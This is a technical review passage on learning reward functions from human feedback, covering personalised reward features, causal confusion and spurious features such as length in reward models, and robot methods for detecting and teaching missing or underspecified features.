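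Penalties on the weights help only partly. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that either the features or the weights tended to become very large during training, and traced this to the same freedom to insert a matrix and its inverse. They added a penalty on the squared weights, which fixes the scale but not the directions. For example, if we replace two features that each have a weight of 1 with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the weights become √2 and 0. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, so the penalty is the same. A penalty on absolute values does distinguish them, but it favours the merged feature, at 1.41 against 2, so the simplest account of one person's choices can be one that merges two concepts.

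### What differences between people add

Now suppose a second rater gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 3. Write h for helpfulness and t for honesty, so that the two rewards are r₁ = h + t and r₂ = h + 3t. Then

t = (r₂ − r₁)/2 and h = (3r₁ − r₂)/2.

A model that fits both people must contain enough information to recover both features. It can also represent anyone whose reward is a weighted sum of those features. A person with weights 2 and 1, for example, has the reward 2.5r₁ − 0.5r₂. In general, d people whose weight vectors are linearly independent determine the span of d features, which is the set of all their weighted sums. A second person with weights of 2 and 2 would add nothing, because those weights are proportional to the first person's weights of 1 and 1.

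Learning a single reward from everyone's comparisons loses the differences between users' preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones.

A single reward averages the two signals. As this 2026 paper points out, the reward then scores both kinds of answer about equally, which satisfies neither user.

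Differences between people do not determine the axes, meaning which directions within the span count as the separate features. Applying the matrix A to the features still leaves everyone's rewards unchanged, as long as each person's weights are multiplied by the same A⁻ᵀ. The two raters' rewards, r₁ and r₂, would therefore serve as features just as well as helpfulness and honesty. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that fitting weights by maximum likelihood gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change of the features. It also cites earlier work in which the features learned by common networks, including language models, were determined only up to such a change.

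Fixing the axes takes an extra assumption, such as sparsity. Suppose one rater cares only about helpfulness and another only about honesty. With those two features, each rater needs one non-zero weight. With the sum and the difference, each needs two: 0.5 and 0.5 for the first rater, 0.5 and −0.5 for the second. A learner that looks for features under which everyone's weights are as sparse as possible would now separate the two concepts. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that this recovers the true features, up to their order and scale, given infinitely many tasks that each depend on few features and whose weights vary enough. Their theorem is about prediction in general, and raters may not be so single-minded. If everyone cares about both helpfulness and honesty, sparsity gives no reason to prefer these axes. (A sparse autoencoder makes a related assumption about texts, namely that each one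 activates only a few features.)

### Shared features with personal weights

In 2025, three groups independently proposed reward models that share features across people and give each person separate weights:

r_h(x) = w_h·φ(x)

where h now stands for a person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train φ and the raters' weights together, on comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number. When a new person arrives, they freeze φ and fit only w_h. This is logistic regression on the feature differences between answers, a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably from little data.

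The test of this method used simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of the text, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. The model had no access to these features and learned 32 of its own from 60 simulated raters. A pooled model with one reward for everyone correctly predicted 62.6% of new users' choices. The personalised model predicted 58.9% after five comparisons from each new user, 70.5% after ten, and 76.6% after thirty, so it needed more than five comparisons per user to beat the pooled model.

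The number of raters limits what the features can capture. Barreto and colleagues derived an error bound that goes to zero as the number of raters grows, but not as a fixed group of raters answers more questions. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a new rater.

Bose and colleagues' version, LoRe, learns a small set of shared rewards, each a linear combination of the 4,096 frozen features. Each person's reward is a weighted average of these shared rewards, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This restriction narrows the choice of axes but does not fully determine it, because any wider set of shared rewards whose weighted averages still include everyone's reward fits equally well. The table gives accuracy for people whose comparisons were not used to learn the shared rewards.

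| Data set | Comparisons per new person | One reward for all | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 new annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM, 643 new participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The test on simulated users favours LoRe, because Bose and colleagues created those users by averaging ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users were also weighted sums. The Reddit and PRISM results are stronger evidence because they come from real people. On Reddit, the gain shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the earlier annotators supplied 150 comparisons each instead of 100. Surprisingly, the largest gain came from PRISM, where each new person supplied the least data. This may be because PRISM's participants, who came from 75 countries, disagreed more.

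Shenfeld and colleagues tested personalisation on chatbot responses. Their system chose each question to reduce its uncertainty about a new person's weights. After the person had answered about ten questions, the system steered GPT-4o towards the learned reward, and people preferred the results to the model's default responses 67% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether an ordinary reward model already contains the features that distinguish people. Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of their pooled model to each new user and got 62.9%, no real improvement. They concluded that features learned without distinguishing raters cannot capture how people differ. But that layer had 1,024 weights, far too many to determine from ten comparisons, while the model they proposed had 32. LoRe's results suggest that the number of weights was at least part of the problem, because LoRe uses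 the frozen features of a reward model that scores responses the same way for everyone.

The invertible-matrix argument counts against Barreto and colleagues' further suggestion that each learned feature can be read as a criterion people use to judge answers, because their training identifies at most a span, and the 32 features are one arbitrary set of axes for it. A weight vector may predict a person's choices well without showing what that person values.

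### Causal confusion

A further risk of learning features from feedback is that the learner picks up a spurious one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien and colleagues, was the first systematic study of this risk in preference learning. The experiments used small networks trained from scratch on simulated robots, so the numbers do not carry over to today's language models, but they isolated several causes that still matter.

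The three main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which the robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert on each task's known true reward, mixed random actions into the expert's behaviour to get attempts of varying quality, and used the true reward to decide which attempt in a pair was better. A network learned a reward from 52,326 such comparisons, and a robot then trained on the learned reward.

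| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing robot a higher score than the successful one (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so weak optimisation does not explain these failures.

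The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Its speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. That did little harm at ordinary speeds, but a fast spin made the speed term very large. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Nearly all the training attempts had approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions changed in step with the distance between them. The network learned to reward moving that difference further in one direction, when it should have rewarded bringing it to zero.

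Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Reacher's inputs included distractor features, such as joint angles and speeds, that had no effect on the true reward. Performance improved almost linearly as they removed these. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main error concerned the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which did affect the true reward. A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely in the states the robot reached through optimisation.

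They also added noise to the preferences. One simulated user chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, one discounted earlier parts of each attempt, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply. Even the Bradley-Terry user, who mislabelled less than 3% of the comparisons, introduced enough noise to harm performance. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

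Partial observability had the strongest effect. When the reward network could not observe the food, success in Feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. The network had shifted weight to the distance to the mouth, as well as to a joint angle and parts of the robot's action that did not affect the true reward. The omitted-feature effect therefore also occurs in a learner that can build its own features.

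Learning still failed on Itch Scratching even with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences, no distractors and every relevant input. Scratching requires contact at the right place, movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network could in principle have combined these but did not. Performance rose sharply when the researchers supplied a feature for whether the robot had scratched. Pretraining could help in such cases by supplying high-level features that the network fails to learn from comparisons alone.

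More varied comparisons are one remedy. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks with planted spurious features. In one group of tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. If the recorded agents mostly walk to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and a learner can mistake still water for the goal. Their method looks for the recorded attempt whose rank would be most informative about the reward, then places it in a complete ranking of the attempts selected so far. In a task with lava, the average true return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. Two of the other tasks showed little or no improvement, and the statistical evidence is weak because each task had only five runs.

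### Spurious features in language reward models

Length is the best-known spurious feature in language reward models. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study when a learner can separate spurious factors from genuine ones. If researchers can measure the spurious attribute, and the factors related to it vary enough as it changes, the learner can recover all the factors that are independent of it, but only up to an invertible transformation, so the axes remain unknown. But thoroughness tends to come with length, so the method would treat it as spurious and drop it from the reward.

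When the spurious attribute is unknown, Ng and colleagues use differences between raters. They prove that, for linear rewards and sufficiently varied raters, a learner can recover the factors that all the raters share. These are the genuine factors only if every rater uses all the genuine factors and no spurious factor influences every rater. If every rater prefers longer answers, the learner will treat length as genuine, and if one rater is indifferent to honesty, the learner will leave honesty out. The paper's experiments cover only the case where the spurious attribute is known.

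*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also splits the representation into causal and non-causal parts. Its reward model was substantially less sensitive to length and sycophancy than strong alternatives. However, a reward model can pass a test for one bias and still cause problems when used to train a chatbot.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a length penalty. They trained a small Llama model against a standard reward model, with and without the penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift.

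A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Chatbot training usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model, and the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β here sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. Let the reward give length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, with β = 1. The average length then changes by 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the average confidence by 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, because the weight on length lowers confidence by as much as the weight on confidence raises it. If engineers remove the weight on length, the average length ends up 0.25 below the original model's and the average confidence 0.5 above.

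An audit on a fixed set of answers would show that the weight on length has fallen to zero and the weight on confidence is unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such data can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and measuring how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness change in the resulting answers. If the bias moves to a feature that nobody is tracking, these measurements will show at most an unexplained drop in quality.

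## Detecting that the known features do not explain the feedback

Learning features from feedback takes more data than a household robot is likely to get. A robot can instead start with a short list of known features and look for signs that the list is incomplete or that the feedback so far is insufficient. If the list leaves out the laptop, the robot needs a new feature. One test looks for missing features using the effort a person puts into corrections. The robot may instead have a feature for the laptop but need more evidence about its weight, because the owner's demonstrations passed the laptop at many different distances. Another test looks for this problem by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations.

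### Wasted effort as a sign of a missing feature

Suppose the arm has features for the cup's height and tilt but none for the laptop. As the arm moves, the owner pushes it sideways, away from the laptop, and the cup also dips a little. Height is the only known feature that changes, so a standard learner infers that the owner wants the cup lower, and from then on the arm carries the cup closer to the table.

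Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, start from the assumption that people avoid unnecessary effort. If a much smaller push would have lowered the cup by the same amount, the owner probably meant something else. The robot therefore measures the push a, works out how it would alter the rest of the path, and computes the known features of the altered path. It then searches for a\*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. Its confidence that the known features explain the push is

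β̂ = k / (2λ(‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the price the person puts on effort.

This β̂ estimates the β in the Boltzmann model, where the probability of push a is here proportional to exp(β(R − λ‖a‖²)). All pushes with the same effect on the known features earn the same reward R, so R cancels when the robot compares them, and only the effort term remains. The formula gives the β that makes the actual push most probable, using an approximation to the sum over alternative pushes. Because R cancels, the robot can run the test before it knows any of the weights.

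In this example, k/(2λ) is 1 for simplicity. The owner pushes almost straight down with a squared size of 9, and the smallest push that lowers the cup equally has a squared size of 8, so the confidence is 1/(9 − 8) = 1. The sideways push also has a squared size of 9, but a downward push with a squared size of 1 would have lowered the cup equally, so the confidence is 1/(9 − 1) = 1/8. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot updates the weight on height after the downward push. After the sideways push, a robot that uses the 2022 method of Bobu and colleagues asks the owner to teach it a new feature.

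A fixed threshold is crude, because the estimate depends on the absolute amount of wasted effort. If the owner repeats the downward push twice as hard, the squared sizes become 36 and 32 and the confidence falls to 1/4, even though the push is aimed just as well.

The 2018 paper calibrated the estimate on real pushes instead. Twelve people each corrected a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup, changing its distance from the table, its distance from their body, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these trials. The researchers later computed what its confidence would have been if it had known various subsets of the features. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for pushes about unknown features. For pushes about known features, it varied widely because some people corrected more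 efficiently than others. The robot can use these two distributions to estimate the probability that a new push concerns something it knows, and it makes a smaller update when that probability is low.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the method. In its user study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks the robot had no feature for the fault. In those tasks, a robot that estimated its confidence ended significantly closer to the desired feature values than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the feature, the two methods performed equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence estimate. The benefit came entirely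 from not changing the weights on the known features, since a robot that discounts a push still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

### The same test on demonstrations

A demonstration has no single push to measure, so Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer β and the weights together. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features (efficiency, height above the table and closeness to the laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the weightings had the same length, because doubling the weights and halving β would otherwise leave the predictions unchanged. If every weighting is most plausible at a low β, none explains the demonstration well.

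Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to the table under four sets of conditions.

| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weighting for 10 of 12 people |
| Keep away from your body | No | Low confidence in every weighting |
| Keep away from your body, from another starting position | No | High confidence, for some paths, that the laptop was what mattered |
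| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weighting from all 12 together |

The third case is a missed detection, another instance of the omitted-feature problem. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the known laptop feature explained them well. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence.

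The fourth case is closer to a false alarm. The robot's feature added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best possible demonstration was to lower the cup to the table immediately and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which felt more natural but which the robot treated as a mistake.

Low confidence can therefore have several causes. Suppose the owner does want the cup lower but has an awkward grip, so that only 1 of the 9 units of squared effort goes into lowering it. The confidence is 1/8, the same as for the push away from the laptop, so the robot will ask about a feature that doesn't exist. Repeated pushes might distinguish the two cases, since clumsiness should waste effort in varying directions while a missing laptop feature should keep producing pushes away from the laptop. But β̂ depends only on the amount of wasted effort, not its direction. Bobu and colleagues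 acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

High confidence does not guarantee that the known features are sufficient either, especially when the reward model is flexible. A large neural network can fit a reward that explains almost any single demonstration, so the test has little misfit to detect. More varied feedback helps, because one wrong reward is less likely to explain all of it. The test is therefore most useful for robots with a handful of features, and all of these experiments used such robots.

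### Variation as a sign of an underspecified feature

A person who carries a cup past a laptop ten times while concentrating on keeping it upright will hold the tilt nearly constant and pass the laptop at many different distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this pattern to find features that the demonstrations leave undetermined. They give each feature its own β, so that the probability of a path is proportional to

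exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ).

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probability, so a feature the person doesn't care about (wᵢ = 0) looks the same as one the person cares about but neglected (βᵢ = 0). The robot can notice that one of the two has happened, but it has to ask which.

The robot first computes the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. If four paths pass the laptop at 10, 30, 50 and 70 centimetres, the variance in distance is about 667 square centimetres. Whether that is large depends on the feature and the scene, so the researchers simulated demonstrators attending to each possible subset of the features, and recorded how much each feature varied when it was attended to and when it was neglected. Suppose a variance of 667 is eight times as likely when demonstrators neglect the distance as when they attend to it.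 If the two were equally probable beforehand, the probability of neglect is now 8/9. The robot makes this calculation for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.

Irrelevant features also vary widely, and a robot that asked about all of them would waste people's time. So a language model, GPT-5.2, first removes any feature that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. The robot then names the remaining uncertain features and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns the weights, it assumes that the new demonstrations are informative about the named features and the old ones about the rest.

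In simulation, people gave a robot arm ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five targeted ones. The robot recovered the true reward better when the targets were chosen by variance than when they were chosen at random. These simulations favour the method, because the simulated people either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, just as the reference demonstrators did. An underspecified feature can also be harmless. When the demonstrators neglected height above the table, the robot performed well from the start, because paths that served the other three features happened to stay low.

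Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Everyone knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. In one condition the robot only requested demonstrations, in another it first performed the task as it currently understood it, and in the third it said which feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. The researchers measured the change in the true reward of the paths that the robot rated highest, as a fraction of the range across all test paths.

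| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 |
| Robot performs the task first | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant, but most of it seems to come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, the change in the third condition was −0.017, no better than in the others. When they used the feature-specific weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature justifies that weighting because it gives the robot a reason to believe that the person attended to that feature. The evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better is weaker.

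It also did not test the variance calculation on people, because the robot always named the feature that the researchers had chosen. One result points to a difficulty with using the calculation on demonstrations from several people. When the robot named the person's body as the uncertain feature, the standard deviation of that feature across participants was 0.099, compared with 0.022 after a simple request. Some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. A robot that pooled demonstrations from a household could therefore mistake disagreement about a feature for neglect of it. The result doesn't refute the idea that one attentive person is consistent, because the differences were between people.

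### Using the diagnosis to choose comparisons

Requesting more demonstrations relies on someone who has already had trouble demonstrating that feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot ask for preference comparisons instead. A common approach is to form a belief about the weights from demonstrations, then choose the comparisons expected to reduce uncertainty in that belief the most. However, if the demonstrations did not account for the laptop, the robot may be confident in a wrong weight for it and use its first questions to correct the error.

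The new method edits the robot's belief before the first question. It keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about the well-covered features, discards what it inferred about the underspecified ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the underspecified features, so the usual rule for choosing questions selects pairs of paths that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

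Across 20 simulated configurations, the edited belief outperformed the standard one by 13.0% after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in a kitchen scene. If the robot wrongly classed a well-covered feature as underspecified, it discarded a good estimate and did worse until the comparisons had produced a new one.

Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks, with and without the edited belief and with and without an explanation. The edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers again gave the robot the correct list of underspecified features, so the study shows that a correct diagnosis helps but not how often the robot would reach one. These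 participants reported far less physical demand than the people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

Focusing on one feature has a drawback. In simulations with a single underspecified feature, performance with explanations peaked early and then declined. Someone who compares two paths only by their distance from the laptop shows that they prefer more distance, but not how much extra height or tilt they would accept to get it. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the person's attention as the uncertainty shrinks, but have not yet tested this.

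### Where variation misleads

Low variation in a feature may not reflect what the person wants. If the laptop always sits at the far edge of the desk, every path may pass it at about 60 centimetres, even if the owner never thinks about it. The robot may then class the laptop as well covered and not ask about it. Merker and colleagues list features that stay constant during training among the causes of underspecification, yet their test treats low variance as a sign of attention. The simulated comparisons protect against this only if they reproduce the actual desk, so that attentive and neglectful demonstrators show the same low variance and the robot learns that variance is uninformative. High variation can also come from the situation, for instance when the start and end points force some paths close to the laptop. The calculation also assumes that features vary independently, which is false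 when two objects stand side by side.

The language model's filter adds another risk because it selects features based on what a typical person would want, and its instructions are to reject any feature whose importance is unclear. The robot may therefore never ask about an owner's unusual concern, such as keeping coffee away from an heirloom bowl. The method that edits the robot's belief also pushes the weight of such a feature towards zero, so the owner's later choices have to overcome that assumption.

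The variation test also cannot discover a feature outside its candidate list. If a robot arm has no feature for its distance from the laptop, it cannot compute how much that distance varies. The owner's detours around the laptop may instead make the cup's height vary, and the robot will then ask how high to carry the cup.

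## Asking people to teach features

If a robot has no feature for the laptop, someone has to supply one. The owner can teach it directly by moving the robot's arm, say which feature decided a choice between two paths, or judge which paths are similar. Moving the arm demands the most of the owner, who must already know what the robot is missing, but it produces a feature with a known meaning. The owner can judge which paths are similar without knowing what is missing, but the resulting features have no names.

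### Feature traces

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) asked people to teach features through feature traces. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner holds the arm directly above it, where closeness is highest, and guides the arm away until the distance feels safe. The robot assumes that closeness falls along the way, and that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. The owner could instead rate the closeness of many arm positions numerically, and the robot could fit a feature to those ratings, but this would take a very large number of labels, and people are unreliable at giving precise ones.

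The new feature φ is a neural network that takes the raw state as input. It learns from pairs of states in the same trace, where s comes before s′ and should therefore have the higher value. The ordering loss is

L_order = −Σ log σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a feature in place of a reward, so it tolerates an occasional wobble in the wrong direction.

Order within each trace is not enough. One trace could run from 5 down to 3 and another from 1 down to 0, and both would have the right order even though both began directly above the laptop. A second loss therefore compares the starting states of different traces with each other, and does the same for the end states:

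L_equiv = −Σ [log σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)) + log σ(φ(s′) − φ(s))].

A pair adds 1.39 to this loss when its two values are equal and 2.25 when they differ by 2, so training pulls the values together. The equivalence loss also trains the network to ignore irrelevant differences. If one trace starts 10 centimetres above the keyboard and another starts 50 centimetres above it, both starting points must get the same value. This favours learning horizontal distance, which is what the owner means, rather than straight-line distance.

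Traces in the 2022 version of the method by Bobu and colleagues average 31 states, and a trace of that length contains 31 × 30/2 = 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equivalence pairs, 45 of starting states and 45 of end states. These counts overstate how much the owner has contributed, because the order of 31 states follows from the 30 comparisons between neighbours. Even so, one movement of the arm gives 30 comparisons, while choosing between two paths gives one. Because the ordered pairs outnumber the equivalence pairs by about 50 to 1, the 2022 version repeats each equivalence pair five times and multiplies the equivalence loss by ten.

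Some features have no smooth path from their highest value to their lowest. For these, the owner can add a percentage, for instance to show that a trace starts at 30% of the feature's range.

The robot asks for traces when a push produces low confidence in its known features. It pauses, collects the traces, trains φ, rescales it so that its weight is comparable with the others, and adds it to the reward with a weight of zero. At this point the robot's behaviour has not changed, because it knows what closeness is but not whether the owner likes it. It then returns to the push that it could not explain. If Φ(τ) is a feature's total along the planned path and Φ(τ_H) its total along the path after the push, the weight changes by

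w ← w + α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)),

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the push lowers total closeness from 4 to 1, and α is 0.1. The new weight is then −0.3, and the robot plans a path that stays farther from the laptop. The method updates only the feature that changed most, or the new feature if the robot has just learned one, because people tend to correct one thing at a time. If the cup also dipped a little during the push, the weight on height stays as it was.

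### How well people taught

In the first tests, an expert who knew how the algorithm worked used traces to teach a seven-jointed arm six features: height above the table, the tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop in a new place, closeness to a person (with more room needed in front than at the side), and a feature that penalised passing over or between two objects. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one on 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. The two-object feature was the hardest to learn. With up to 40 traces, the network learned its general shape but missed the finer structure.

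Twelve people without this expertise then taught three of the features, giving ten traces for each. The pandemic forced the study online, so participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. The features they taught had far smaller errors than an untrained network's, and the difference from the expert's was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), although a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Those who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned the right thing, even before they saw the result. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had described each feature to them, so the study did not test whether people can work out for themselves which features the robot is missing.

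A better feature is useful only if it leads to a better reward. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learned the reward from demonstrations. When one feature was missing, they also gave this network the features the robot already knew.

| Features taught | Teacher | Learned reward compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
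|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert | Closer to the true reward in all three tasks |
| One missing feature | Novices | Closer to the true reward |
| All features, from scratch | Expert | Clearly better with two or three features, similar with one |
| All features, from scratch | Novices | No reliable advantage |

The last result shows how errors accumulate when a reward combines several badly taught features. But the comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because they had only a mouse while the competing network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage of teaching features is better established when one feature is missing. In that case, the competing network's demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces, and its reward did not steadily improve with more demonstrations.

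*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* started a line of research in which robots ask about features separately from rewards, and much of the later work tries to reduce what the teacher has to do. Merker and colleagues' requests for focused demonstrations are part of this research, but they work only for features already on the robot's list. For a new feature, traces still require the teacher to know clearly what is missing and be able to show it gradually. The 2021 paper gives comfort as an example of something too abstract to teach this way, and suggests that sharp limits, such as a zone the arm must never enter, would be awkward to teach. Traces also suit an arm better than a chatbot, because a person can't move an answer gradually from misleading to honest.

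### Asking which feature decided a choice

People can often say why they prefer something even when they cannot demonstrate it. Basu and colleagues therefore asked people to choose between two paths and also name the feature most responsible for their choice.

To learn from the answer, the robot needs a model of how people select a reason. Let ΔΦ_f be the difference between the two paths in feature f. That feature contributes w_f ΔΦ_f to the difference in reward, and the model assumes that people usually name the feature with the largest contribution:

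P(f | w) = exp(β|w_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β|wᵢ ΔΦᵢ|).

Here β measures how reliably they do so. The model treats the choice c and the reason f as independent once the weights are known, so Bayes' rule gives

P(w | c, f) ∝ P(w) P(c | w) P(f | w).

The two level paths from the coffee example show what this adds. The path over the laptop has 0.8 more closeness and 0.2 more height than the path around it, and the same tilt. The owner's true weights on closeness and height are −3 and −1, which give a reward difference of 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6. Weights of −1 and −9 would give 0.8 + 1.8, which is also 2.6. Under both weightings, the owner is predicted to choose the path around the laptop 93% of the time, so the robot cannot learn from the choice which weighting is correct. If β is 1, the owner names closeness with probability 83% under the true weights and 24% under the others. A robot that initially considered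 the two weightings equally likely would give the true weights a 78% chance after hearing "closeness".

In simulated driving tasks, asking for reasons led to a more accurate reward from the same number of questions. Ten people with driving experience then answered 20 questions of each type. In new traffic situations, they chose the car trained with reasons over the car trained on comparisons alone 74% of the time. Part of the gain may come from easier comparisons. To get useful reasons, the algorithm favoured pairs of paths that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are probably easier to judge. In a pilot study, the estimated β for people's choices was 5.65 when the robot also asked for reasons and 1.6 when it did not.

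Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know". In simulations with one true reward, this raised the probability that the robot assigned to weightings close to the truth from about 0.6 to 0.8. But when the robot anticipated these answers when choosing its questions, the probability dropped to 0.23, about as low as when people gave no reasons. The researchers suspected that this interacted badly with their rule for choosing questions, which considers only how much of the space of weightings an answer would remove.

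Asking for reasons helps with underspecified features more than missing ones. The person picks a reason from the robot's list, and if closeness to the laptop is not on it, they may pick "height" as the nearest answer. The robot would then become more confident in the wrong explanation.

### Learning from what people leave out

When people explain a choice, they usually mention what mattered and skip what didn't. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) treats these omissions as evidence that the unmentioned features didn't matter. If the owner prefers the path around the laptop "because it stays away from the laptop", they would presumably still prefer it if the two paths' heights were swapped. The method therefore adds a second comparison, with a height of 0.3 for the path over the laptop and 0.5 for the path around it, and records the same preference.

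To see how the extra comparison affects training, let a be the amount that the mentioned features add to the reward difference, and b the amount that the unmentioned ones add. The real choice has probability σ(a + b) and the invented one σ(a − b). The derivative of their combined log-likelihood with respect to b is

σ(a − b) − σ(a + b),

which is zero when b is zero, negative when b is positive and positive when b is negative. The two comparisons together therefore push the influence of the unmentioned features towards zero. In the example, weights of −1 and −9 give the invented choice a probability of only 27%, while the true weights give it 90%.

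With k unmentioned features, the method can exchange the values of any subset of them, which yields up to 2ᵏ − 1 new comparisons. If a person mentions one of six features, a single answer can produce 31 more. The method assumes that people are indifferent to the features they don't mention. The arm's owner cares a little about height, so repeated exchanges would make the weight on height too small. Peng and colleagues limited this risk by exchanging only the values that appeared in the original pair, so they did not assume that the person would ignore those features at every possible value.

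They also asked which option was better on each feature separately, for example whether a person preferred the colour of one mushroom or the other. A second Bradley-Terry loss trains each feature's part of the reward on these answers, and the total loss is

(1 − β)L_options + βL_features,

where β here sets the balance between the two, and 0.5 worked best. This requires a reward that is a sum of separate parts. The paper's own counterexample is somebody who prefers footballs to basketballs without caring about the colour, size or bounce of balls in general.

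In a simulated foraging task, mushrooms had six features with three possible values each. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. A second task used real descriptions of flight preferences, and GPT-4 listed the features each one mentioned. The descriptions were messy, but the method still beat comparisons alone across 20 reward functions.

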